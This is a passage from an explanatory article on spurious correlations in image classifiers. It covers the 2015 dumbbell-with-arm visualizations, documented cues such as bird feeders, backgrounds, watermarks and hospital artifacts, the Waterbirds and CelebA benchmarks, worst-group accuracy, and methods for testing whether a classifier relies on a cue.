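# Removing spurious correlations from image classifiers by editing learned features

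## The dumbbell with an arm attached

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dumbbell" or "hummingbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labelled photographs. Along with the object, a network often learns something that merely tends to appear beside it. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. One remedy is to collect more varied photographs and retrain the network. Another is to find the features in the trained network that carry the unwanted cue and change only those.

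An early and well-known example is *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post of June 18 by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They ran a classifier in reverse to produce pictures, which they used to check what it had learned about each class. A network that has learned "fork" properly should have picked up the handle and the two to four tines, and should ignore colour and size. The four pictures they published for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

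The authors guessed at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They gave no count of training photographs with and without arms. They wrote that visualization can help to correct such "training mishaps", but the post doesn't describe retraining the network, editing it, or testing it on a photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor.

### Layers, features and logits

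Networks like those Mordvintsev and colleagues used have about 10 to 30 layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones the layer below computed. The numbers a layer computes for an image are called its activations, and the unit that computes each one is called a neuron. Roughly, early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

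A feature is something in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a forearm. It may be a single neuron, but some neurons respond to several different things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later and longer study of the same kind of picture, shows one neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. So it often helps to treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A feature can then be a direction in that space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. It can also be an entry in a large dictionary of directions that a second network has learned.

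The final layer is simpler than the rest. For each class it multiplies every activation of the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of a class in this way:

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights for that class, and b is a constant. The score is called the logit. In the study's main network, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, n is 2,048. Finally, the softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit gets the highest probability. Suppose one of the 2,048 activations is high whenever a forearm is in view, and its weight for "dumbbell" is positive. Then any forearm adds to the dumbbell logit, whether or not the photograph contains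 a dumbbell.

### Drawing with a classifier

Activation maximization, the method behind the 2015 pictures, holds a network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, whereas training adjusts the weights and leaves the photographs unchanged. This is possible because a network is differentiable with respect to its input, so one can compute for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise a chosen score. The procedure starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes these derivatives and nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the score.

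The score can be the activation of one neuron, the activity of a whole layer, or the output for a class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit over the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push down the evidence for rival classes. (This is the standard explanation. It may also just be harder to optimize through the softmax.)

Without constraints, the procedure fills the image with fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the network but that people can't recognise. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers have penalised fine detail directly, or shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly between steps so that fragile patterns disappear. A learned model of real photographs can also serve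 as the constraint. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the learned model.

The arms in the dumbbell picture very probably came from the classifier, because the constraint is a rule about neighbouring pixels and doesn't make arms more likely. If the constraint had added them, we would learn nothing about the classifier from the picture. *Feature Visualization* reports that the 2015 work also explored Gaussian mixture priors, a fairly simple kind of statistical model, for its class pictures. This weakens the inference a little, though it is hard to see how such a model would add a forearm to a dumbbell.

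The picture does show that arms raise the dumbbell score, at least in images like those the procedure passed through, because every step changed the pixels to increase the score and arms emerged. Looking through the training photographs could not have established this, since arms would appear there whether or not the network used them.

The network may not need the arm, because the procedure keeps adding whatever raises the score and never checks whether the score was already high enough. In *Feature Visualization*, the picture for one neuron had two eyes and suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures and pushed them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture.

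The pictures also don't show that an arm is enough by itself, because they contain dumbbells too. The Conversation's commentary *What the dog fish and camel bird can tell us* interprets the result as "the dumbbell requiring an arm" and compares it to believing that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes. That may be true of this network, but testing it would require showing the network dumbbells without arms.

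### How training picks up the arm

Neuhaus and colleagues define the problem in stages. An arm is a correlated feature of the class "dumbbell" if it often appears in photographs with dumbbells but also appears in photographs without them. It becomes a spurious feature once the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and a harmful spurious feature if the arm alone is enough for the classifier to answer "dumbbell". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, adopts much the same definitions. Both papers note that using context is not always harmful, since people do it too.

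A spurious cue is something in a photograph that tends to appear with a class but is not part of it. The term is safer than "feature", which already has a meaning inside the network. A spurious cue is harmful if it can trigger the class on its own. A classifier's reliance on a cue is the degree to which changing the cue changes the output. A network may have a feature for arms, and need it for other classes, without the dumbbell score depending on it.

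Training can work as intended and still make the network rely on the arm. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The label applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels belong to the dumbbell. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 dumbbell photographs contain an arm, compared with 5 of every 100 other photographs, so arms are eighteen times as common in dumbbell photographs. Giving the arm a positive weight for the dumbbell class then reduces the error, especially where the dumbbell is small, blurred or half hidden. If the 2015 guess is literally right and every dumbbell in the training set had an arm on it, there was no dumbbell photograph to discourage this reliance.

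Classifiers can also learn much rarer cues. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder fully visible in only 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%, yet classifiers still learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds. They also found that classifiers of quite different designs shared the same cues, and they take this as a sign that the problem comes mainly from the training set.

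Ordinary testing does little to reveal that a classifier relies on the arm. The test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so the arm is as useful in the test as it was in training, and the classifier can still score well.

### False alarms and misses

A classifier that relies on an arm to recognize dumbbells can label an arm without a dumbbell as "dumbbell" (a false alarm) or fail to recognize a dumbbell without an arm, such as one on the floor (a miss). The definition of a harmful spurious cue covers only false alarms. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes to spurious correlations up to 15% of the errors that the best models of the time made on man-made objects. It also counts only false alarms, where a model predicts a class that is absent from the image because something that often accompanies that class is present.

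Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measure the two faults separately. They divide photographs into four groups, according to whether the object is there and whether the cue is there, and ask a model whether it sees the object. Two differences matter:

- Among photographs with the object, the share of "yes" answers with the cue minus the share without it. A large difference means that the model misses the object when the cue is gone.
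- Among photographs without the object, the same subtraction. A large difference means that the cue sets off false alarms.

The faults may need different repairs, and a small example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose a dumbbell logit has only three activations, for weight plates, a handle and a forearm. Their weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the constant is −1.0. The activations are 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0 when the corresponding object or part is in view, and zero otherwise. A dumbbell in someone's hand scores 3.0 + 1.0 + 2.4 − 1.0 = 5.4. The classifier predicts "dumbbell" if this score exceeds the highest logit of any other class, which for simplicity stays the same throughout.

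| Photograph | Highest rival logit | Original dumbbell logit | Forearm weight set to zero | Plate weight raised to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 3.2 | 5.4, correct | 3.0, wrong | 6.4, correct |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 3.6 | 3.0, miss | 3.0, miss | 4.0, correct |
| Arm alone | 1.0 | 1.4, false alarm | −1.0, correct | 1.4, false alarm |

Setting the forearm weight to zero stops the false alarm. The dumbbell on the floor is still missed, because its score never included a forearm, and the edit creates a new error on the dumbbell in a hand, whose score had depended partly on the arm. Strengthening the evidence from the plates fixes the miss on the floor but not the false alarm. In a real network, an edit would usually shift the rival logits too, so the effects would be less cleanly separated.

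Editing is harder when the network has hardly any evidence of the object to strengthen. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that one strong classifier never learned to recognise an ice-hockey puck, only the players and the rink around it. Removing those cues would leave the network with little evidence for identifying a puck.

### Later tests on dumbbells

Dumbbells did turn up in later studies. The supplement to the 2023 conference version of *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus and colleagues, lists "athlete" as a spurious cue for the dumbbell class. The team collected 75 photographs that show the cue but no dumbbell, had two people check each one, and included only photographs that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers labelled "dumbbell". The collection therefore proves that several classifiers make this error on real photographs, but it cannot show how often, because photographs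 that fewer than two classifiers mislabelled were excluded. The errors may also have been partly due to faces, sports clothes or gym equipment rather than arms alone, and Neuhaus and colleagues describe their labels as coarse.

Singla and Feizi searched ImageNet earlier and reported no spurious cue for dumbbells. This is weak evidence against one, since they inspected only the five highest-ranked neurons for each class.

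Hosseini and colleagues tested five multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, on 100 ImageNet classes, including dumbbells. For each model they report the cue with the largest effect. In photographs with a dumbbell, the models recognized it 6.0 to 12.7 percentage points less often when that cue was missing. The cue was a kettlebell for one model, a yoga block for two, floor tiles for another, and a fitness tracker for Llama 3.2, which had the largest drop. People wear fitness trackers on their wrists, so this last result may partly reflect arms. In photographs without a dumbbell, the strongest cue for all five models was a weight plate, which raised wrong "yes" answers by only 2.0 to 3.3 points.

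These effects are modest, and in every model both figures are below the average for the 100 classes. Each share comes from three questions about each of 50 photographs, so 2.0 points is three answers out of 150, which a single photograph could account for. Picking the largest effect from a list of candidates also tends to inflate it. A weight plate is a doubtful example of a spurious cue, because many dumbbells have plates. Still, no model had the same top cue for misses as for false alarms, which is some reason to look for the two kinds of cue separately.

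The published tables list only the top cue for each model, so an arm or an athlete may have ranked lower or may not have been a candidate. Neither research team compared dumbbells held in a hand with dumbbells that no one was holding. Real photographs therefore give some direct support for the false alarm, but the miss suggested by the 2015 pictures remains a plausible guess.

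## Spurious cues found in image recognition

Many spurious cues are better documented than the arm on the dumbbell. They include objects, backgrounds, marks on the picture, and traces of the equipment that made it. Editing a cue out of a network requires knowing how easily the cue can be separated from the object being classified. Comparing the network's activations on pictures of the same scene with and without the cue shows what the cue contributes, and the edit can then target that contribution. Where the cue and the object overlap, the edit is more likely to remove legitimate evidence too, a loss called collateral damage.

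### Objects that appear together

Neuhaus and colleagues identified the bird feeder as a spurious cue for "hummingbird" with a method that splits the activations of a class's training photographs into components and shows what each component responds to. They then looked for photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of their examples show bees on a feeder, which the classifiers labelled "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

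The team also collected three sets of ten pictures without consulting any model. Their main network labelled six of the ten feeder pictures "hummingbird", seven of the ten pictures of American flags "flagpole", and eight of the ten pictures of canals and buildings "gondola". The samples are small, but the errors are clearly not rare.

A feeder is easy to separate from a hummingbird because one can photograph it without the bird. But the network component that responds to feeders also responds to red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate.

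Graffiti is harder to separate from freight cars. The same search found 179 photographs of graffiti, with no freight car in them, that all four classifiers labelled "freight car". Each can appear without the other, as in photographs of graffiti on a wall or of a clean freight car, but when graffiti is on a freight car, it covers the surface that identifies the freight car.

Some cues that are spurious for one class are legitimate evidence for another. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". An edit that stopped the whole network from detecting water jets would also remove evidence for "fountain".

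### Backgrounds

Cows mostly appear on pasture in photographs, so classifiers learn to associate them with grass. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) traces the example to a 2018 study by Beery and colleagues, who pointed out that classifiers can fail to recognize cows on beaches, where there is no grass.

In an older example, a classifier learns snow as a sign of wolves and reports a wolf where there is none. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list it among the popular cases and credit Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, then tested whether an explanation of the classifier's answers would help people notice that it relied on snow.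 The case therefore shows that a classifier can learn this cue, but not that ordinary training photographs lead to it.

A model that relies on street scenes to recognize fire hydrants can miss hydrants elsewhere and report ones that aren't there. Hosseini and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

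Backgrounds usually surround the object without covering it, so one can cut the object out and paste it onto another background. But one can only replace the background, not remove it, and the new one may contain its own cues. Snow and grass are also useful evidence for other classes, such as skis.

### Marks on the picture

A copyright tag is probably the easiest cue to separate from the object in a picture. Delzer and Bender cite a classifier, from a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, that predicted "horse" because of a tag in the corner of the picture. Such a classifier can wrongly predict "horse" for any other picture with the tag. The tag doesn't touch the horse, so one can crop it out or paint over it. The 2019 paper introduced a method that uses heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the answer. The method sorts many heatmaps into clusters,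 so a group of horse pictures with all the colour in one corner stands out.

Written words can have a similar effect on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures and that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that attaching a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a household object makes CLIP classify the object as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the error and later repaired it by rewriting weights. The piece of paper hides part of the object, but it is flat and has sharp edges, so they could cover the word with a white patch to get a matching picture without the cue.

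The word "iPod" is a slightly more relevant cue than the copyright tag. Words in a picture often name what it shows, so using them can help a model that learns from captions. CLIP goes wrong by giving the word more weight than the visible object.

### Medical images

In 2018 Zech and colleagues investigated why a pneumonia detector did poorly on chest X-rays from other hospitals. The network had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from metal tokens in the images. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, but relying on it could cause false alarms at one hospital and missed cases at another.

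To check tissue for cancer, laboratories stain it to make the cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. Delzer and Bender describe networks that classified slides as cancerous based on the staining pattern of a particular laboratory or scanner, because that pattern correlated with malignancy in the training data. Such networks can misdiagnose slides from other laboratories or scanners.

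In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish cues that have a definite place in the image, such as rulers and band-aids in photographs of skin lesions, from cues that don't, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness caused by different scanners. Band-aids mostly appear beside benign lesions, so a network may learn to classify a lesion near a band-aid as benign and miss a melanoma.

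One can mask a metal token on an X-ray, but the image's brightness, which varies with the scanner, may still reveal the hospital. The stain on a tissue slide has no outline to mask, and it also makes the cells visible. Pahde and colleagues add that a network may use the same features for a cue and for real evidence. For example, features that respond to the colours of a melanoma may also respond to natural variation in skin tone.

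The arm occupies a distinct region of the image. It resembles the bird feeder in that arms and dumbbells are easy to photograph separately. But when someone holds a dumbbell, their fingers hide the handle, so erasing the hand leaves a gap where the handle should be. A network might also have a single feature for a hand gripping a bar, which would be evidence of both the arm and the dumbbell. The arm is therefore probably harder to edit out than a copyright tag and easier than a stain, but this is a guess based only on the images.

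### Three test sets

To measure how well a repair works, researchers need images labeled for both the cue and the class, including some in which one appears without the other. Most work on the subject uses the same few datasets.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs along hand-drawn outlines and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue.

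CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. In the version that researchers use for spurious cues, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the cue is the person's gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of pictures in each group:

| Test set | Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
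| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the expected background. In the test set, the backgrounds are evenly split within each class, so they no longer help predict the class. In CelebA, the proportions are roughly the same in the training and test sets.

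UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), is a dataset with two spurious cues. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture shows a cut-out car pasted onto a city or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a traffic light or a farm animal. The background and the added object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of added object make eight groups. Li and colleagues found that methods which reduce reliance on one cue often increase reliance on the other.

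Waterbirds and UrbanCars images are collages, so their cues separate from the object almost perfectly. An edit that works on them may do worse when the cue overlaps the object, as when an arm hides part of a dumbbell. CelebA's cue, gender, is spread over the whole face and can't be cut out, but CelebA has a different weakness because gender is not an object or a place that an edit could remove from the scene.

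### Worst-group accuracy

A network can rely on a spurious cue and still have high average accuracy, because the groups of images for which the cue is misleading are small. Waterbirds on land, for example, make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If a test set had the same proportions, a network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this. It is the lowest accuracy among all combinations of class and cue. The table below gives illustrative numbers for 1,000 test photographs, half of which show a dumbbell. The last two columns give the number of correct answers before and after a repair.

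| Group | Photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 50 | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
| Arm alone | 25 | 15 (60%) | 22 (88%) |
| Neither | 475 | 456 (96%) | 456 (96%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **932 (93.2%)** | **932 (93.2%)** |

The repair doubles worst-group accuracy from 40% to 80% and leaves average accuracy unchanged. It also lost 27 correct answers on dumbbells in a hand. Neither average nor worst-group accuracy reflects this collateral damage, so it makes sense to report accuracy for every group.

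The gap is large in real networks too. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average of 98.1% on Waterbirds after ordinary training, with the groups weighted as in the training set. With equal weights the average is 88.1%, and the worst group scores 70.7%. For CelebA the three figures are 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%. Published averages for Waterbirds can therefore differ by ten points because of the weights alone. Sagawa and colleagues use the training proportions, which give the higher average.

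Worst-group accuracy has its own problems. The smallest CelebA test group has only 180 photographs, so misclassifying one more lowers the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, has 133 pictures of waterbirds on land, while the training set has only 56. Someone with a real biased collection would rarely have so many counterexamples. Delzer and Bender tested repairs with skewed validation sets and found that having too few such pictures made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

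A good score may also depend on which birds are in the small group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in that group, and most of the repair methods it compared became noticeably less accurate. One method had scored slightly better than the paper's own on the original test, but its score fell by about 34.7% after the change.

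Waterbirds has another limitation as a test of the dumbbell problem. Every picture contains a bird, and a waterbird that the network misses becomes a false alarm for "landbird". The test can't show what the network does with an empty lake, which is the equivalent of an arm without a dumbbell.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models still make plenty of errors in recent tests, even though these models, including the multimodal ones tested on dumbbells, learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. Such training might be expected to weaken many accidental correlations.

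*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a web-scale image collection for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, a language model proposed 50 scenes that might mislead the model being tested. In one version of the method, an image generator then adjusted each scene until the tested model reported the object but a separate object detector did not. DASH next looked up similar real photographs and kept those that produced the same disagreement. Finally, it checked whether more photographs like these also fooled the tested model, to distinguish systematic errors from isolated ones.

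The search found more than 19,000 clusters of such errors in three models, totaling 950,000 pictures. Many resemble the bird feeder example, such as natural waterfalls labeled as dams. Others are hard to explain, such as beads that one model labeled as leopards and cartoon frogs that another labeled as dams. The researchers checked a sample by eye and found that 5.2% of the pictures did contain the object the model reported and another 7.8% were doubtful, so most of the errors are real.

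Newer models made fewer of these errors. Pictures that had caused an error in one of the three models caused one in the largest Qwen2-VL model 18% of the time on average, and in Llama 3.2 11% of the time. A Qwen2-VL model with a language component about a tenth of the size had a similar error rate to the largest, 19%. These rates apply to pictures selected because they had caused an error in another model, and would be much lower for ordinary photographs.

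Hosseini and colleagues also averaged both kinds of error over their 100 ImageNet classes, again using the strongest cue for each. Qwen3.5, a small open model from February 2026, recognized the object in 97.0% of cases with the cue and 83.3% without it. When the object was absent, the cue raised false alarms from 1.9% to 18.8%. Both gaps are much larger than those for dumbbells.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead of cues, collecting 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers attributed 194 of these errors to a spurious cue. The researchers then generated new pictures with and without each suspected cue, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue.

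OpenAI's o3 answered 29% of these 124 original questions correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 41%. The score is low partly because the collection includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. On the generated pictures with the cue, o3 scored 50%. The reviewers attributed fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's mistakes to a spurious cue, although GPT-4o did the first round of sorting and may have missed some. The collection also defines spurious cues broadly, and includes errors such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, which result from resemblance rather than from a cue that accompanies the object.

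Models have improved greatly since these tests, and the strongest ones of late 2026 may make fewer such errors. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026), a framework for finding unexpected associations, still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, but it bases this on earlier work.

Vision-language models that never trained on the older test sets get mixed results on them. Hosseini and colleagues found that a Qwen model correctly answered that 96% of landbirds on land were not waterbirds, but did so for only 64% of landbirds on water. The collages may confuse such models for other reasons, but that would not easily explain why water would lead them to misclassify landbirds as waterbirds. On CelebA, by contrast, Qwen2-VL recognized blond hair in 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, so the failure to recognize blond men's hair color that made the test set famous has almost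 disappeared.

Good general-purpose features do not protect a classifier from spurious cues if its last layer is trained on biased images. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over small photographs of ten classes, assigning one texture to each class. They kept seven sets of features fixed, including those of the large pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and trained only a simple classifier on top. They tested it on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

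The classifiers got 57% of these pictures right on average when the texture had matched the class only as often as chance in training. They got 45% right when it had matched in 75% of training pictures, and 11% when it had matched in all of them. In that last case, they followed the texture 86% of the time. The texture is artificial, but the drop from 45% to 11% suggests that even a minority of counterexamples in training helps a lot.

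## Finding the cue and showing that the model relies on it

Before editing a classifier, one has to propose a cue, test whether the classifier relies on it, and then find the features that represent it. Without the test, one might remove arm features that the classifier's dumbbell score doesn't depend on, which would reduce accuracy on other classes without fixing anything.

### Proposing a cue

Researchers often first suspect a spurious cue when they look at misclassified photographs, or at generated pictures like the 2015 dumbbells. Heatmaps allow a more systematic search. Delzer and Bender explain layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make them. The method starts with the logit and divides it among the activations of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The total stays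 the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the logit.

In the illustrative dumbbell classifier, when someone is holding the dumbbell, the plates contribute 3.0 to the logit, the handle 1.0 and the forearm 2.4, and the constant of −1.0 brings the total to 5.4. The first division splits this logit in proportion to the three contributions, so the forearm gets 2.4/6.4 of 5.4, or 2.03, while the plates get 2.53 and the handle 0.84. If the forearm activation depended only on the forearm's pixels, those pixels would hold more than a third of the score in the heatmap.

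Delzer and Bender show such heatmaps for a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. Every training picture had a watermark in the corner, which was usually bolder if the person was smiling. In the heatmaps, a bold watermark counts strongly towards "smiling", and in some pictures the mouth hardly counts.

A heatmap covers only one photograph, and someone who happened to look at dumbbells on the floor would see nothing wrong. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method from the 2019 paper on the horse pictures with a copyright tag, compares many heatmaps at once:

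1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class and shrink it, which saves time and makes the result more robust.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it. The strength of the link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ can be exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards zero as they differ. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.
3. From these links, compute a few coordinates for each heatmap so that strongly linked heatmaps end up close together. (The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, starting with the smallest eigenvalues.)
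4. Sort the heatmaps into clusters by their coordinates, and look at the photographs in each cluster.

Delzer and Bender try this on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps form two distinct clusters, one where the classifier relies on colour and one where it relies on the digit's shape. SpRAy can also use relevance values from a deeper layer. People can't read these values as pictures, but the values may separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a hand and the handle it covers.

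SpRAy works less well when few images lack the cue. Delzer and Bender used it to label images by cue in small, heavily skewed datasets, and found that it performed poorly with severe imbalance and with complex features. The way SpRAy links heatmaps may be one reason. In the invented training set, 90 of every 100 dumbbell photographs contain an arm. If SpRAy links each of 100 heatmaps to its 20 nearest neighbours, the heatmap of a dumbbell without an arm has only nine others of its kind to link to. At least eleven of its links go to dumbbells with arms, so the small group tends to merge into the large one. A person looking at the merged cluster might still notice that the heatmaps highlight the arms. The merging does the most harm to the sorting of photographs into those with and without the cue, which many repair methods need.

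*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) presents a related method that makes separate maps for the cue and the real task before grouping the images. On five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, some small groups contained a large proportion of the test errors. The two maps were sometimes entangled, so an edit may be difficult in those cases.

Other methods look inside the network for candidate cues. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a classifier whose weights for a class start as a representation of the class's name, such as "fire truck", and shift towards other concepts during training. The method excludes concepts that belong to the class and ranks the rest. Neural PCA, which found the bird feeder, can also suggest cues. So can the weights of transcoders, which are small networks that imitate a layer using sparse features.

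Unlike activation maximization, a counterfactual explainer starts from a real photograph and looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. That change suggests a possible cue. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the explainer changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. In the dumbbell case, one could start from a photograph of a dumbbell on the floor that the classifier fails to recognize, and check whether the explainer adds an arm.

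Like activation maximization, the explainer needs a constraint, such as a generative model, to keep its pictures realistic. If most dumbbells in the generative model's training images were in people's hands, it might add an arm even when the classifier does not rely on one.

### Changing the cue

The most direct test of reliance is to change the suspected cue, leave everything else alone, and see what happens to the output. Santurkar and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for many cues, using existing photographs:

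1. A segmentation model, which outlines objects and surfaces, finds a concept such as grass throughout a dataset.
2. A style-transfer program repaints those areas in another texture, such as snow.
3. The classifier labels both versions of each photograph, and the drop in accuracy for each class shows how much that class depends on the concept.

Changing the grass in photographs reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, by 25% on croquet balls but did not change its accuracy on collies. Both are among the twenty classes whose photographs most often contain grass. Counting how often grass appears with each class would therefore have raised the same suspicion about both, without showing that the model relies on grass for croquet balls but not for collies.

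The same procedure can start from a class and look for the concepts that matter for recognizing it. The model depended on the nearby dress to recognize a groom, on the road to recognize a race car, and on the person to recognize a tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photos.

The size of the drop also depends on the replacement texture. Giving plants a floral texture reduced accuracy on damselflies by 15% more than making them snowy did. Part of any drop may therefore come from what the model associates with the new texture, or from the texture being strange, so it makes sense to try several textures.

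Repainting by style transfer works better for grass than for arms, because it mostly preserves outlines, and an arm with the texture of wood is still shaped like an arm. The test photographs all contain the class being tested, so they can show when the model misses that class but not when it predicts it wrongly.

An alternative is to hide the cue. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates this for models whose internals are inaccessible. A vision-language model picks the 50 images that best match a concept and finds the patches that show it, about 7% of each image. The method then covers those patches with a blur, a plain colour or one of several other fillings, and records how much the class probability changes. Tokas and colleagues found that several captioning models tended to describe men when a picture contained a tie or a toaster, and women when it contained a cake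 or a hair dryer.

Besides covering a cue to see how a classifier does without it, one also needs to test the cue without the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained classifiers on small pictures of clothes with an added cue that correlated with the type of garment, such as a coloured patch or a background. It then tested them on the garment alone against a plain background, and on the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue would do no better than chance on the cue-only images, while one that relied on it entirely could score 100%.

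### Tests for the dumbbell

The test for the dumbbell has the same two halves. The check for misses compares a photograph of a dumbbell in someone's hand with one of the same dumbbell on a stand in the same place, without the arm. The check for false alarms compares a photograph of an arm in the same pose without a dumbbell with one of the same scene with nobody in it. New photographs are better than edited ones here, because removing the arm with an editing program would require inventing the part of the handle behind the fingers, and painting out the dumbbell may leave a dumbbell-shaped smear that the classifier recognizes.

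The person's face and sports clothes should stay out of the frame, because "athlete" is also a documented cue for this class. It also helps to photograph the hand both empty and gripping a broom handle. If only the broom handle photos produce false alarms, the cue is probably a grip on a bar and not the arm in general.

The control is to remove an unrelated object of about the same size, such as a water bottle on the floor, in the same way as the arm, whether by hand or with an editing program. If the dumbbell score falls just as much, the classifier is probably reacting to the change itself.

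Accuracy alone is a coarse measure, since the answer may stay the same while the evidence shifts. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore use the logit of the class that the model originally predicted:

effect of the cue = logit with the cue − logit without it

They keep only pairs of images in which this effect exceeds a threshold, and discard pairs in which the removal failed or left conspicuous traces. In the illustrative example of a dumbbell in a hand, the effect of the forearm is 5.4 − 3.0 = 2.4. The highest logit among the other classes is 3.2, so the prediction changes too. If that logit were 2.5, the prediction would not change, even though the classifier would rely on the forearm just as much. Recording the gap to the highest other logit is also useful, because lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

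| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Removing the arm lowers the dumbbell logit far more than removing the bottle | The classifier relies on the arm |
| Removing either one lowers it by a similar amount | The test can't distinguish the arm's effect from that of the change itself |
| Neither removal matters | The classifier doesn't rely on the arm in scenes like these, but might when the dumbbell is small or blurred |
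| It misses dumbbells without arms but rarely labels an arm "dumbbell" | It needs stronger evidence from the dumbbell itself |
| It labels arms "dumbbell" but recognizes dumbbells without them | Reducing the arm's contribution may be enough |
| It makes both errors | It probably needs both repairs |
| An arm raises the dumbbell logit, but another class still wins | The classifier relies on the arm, but the arm isn't a harmful cue in these scenes |

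### Represented but not used

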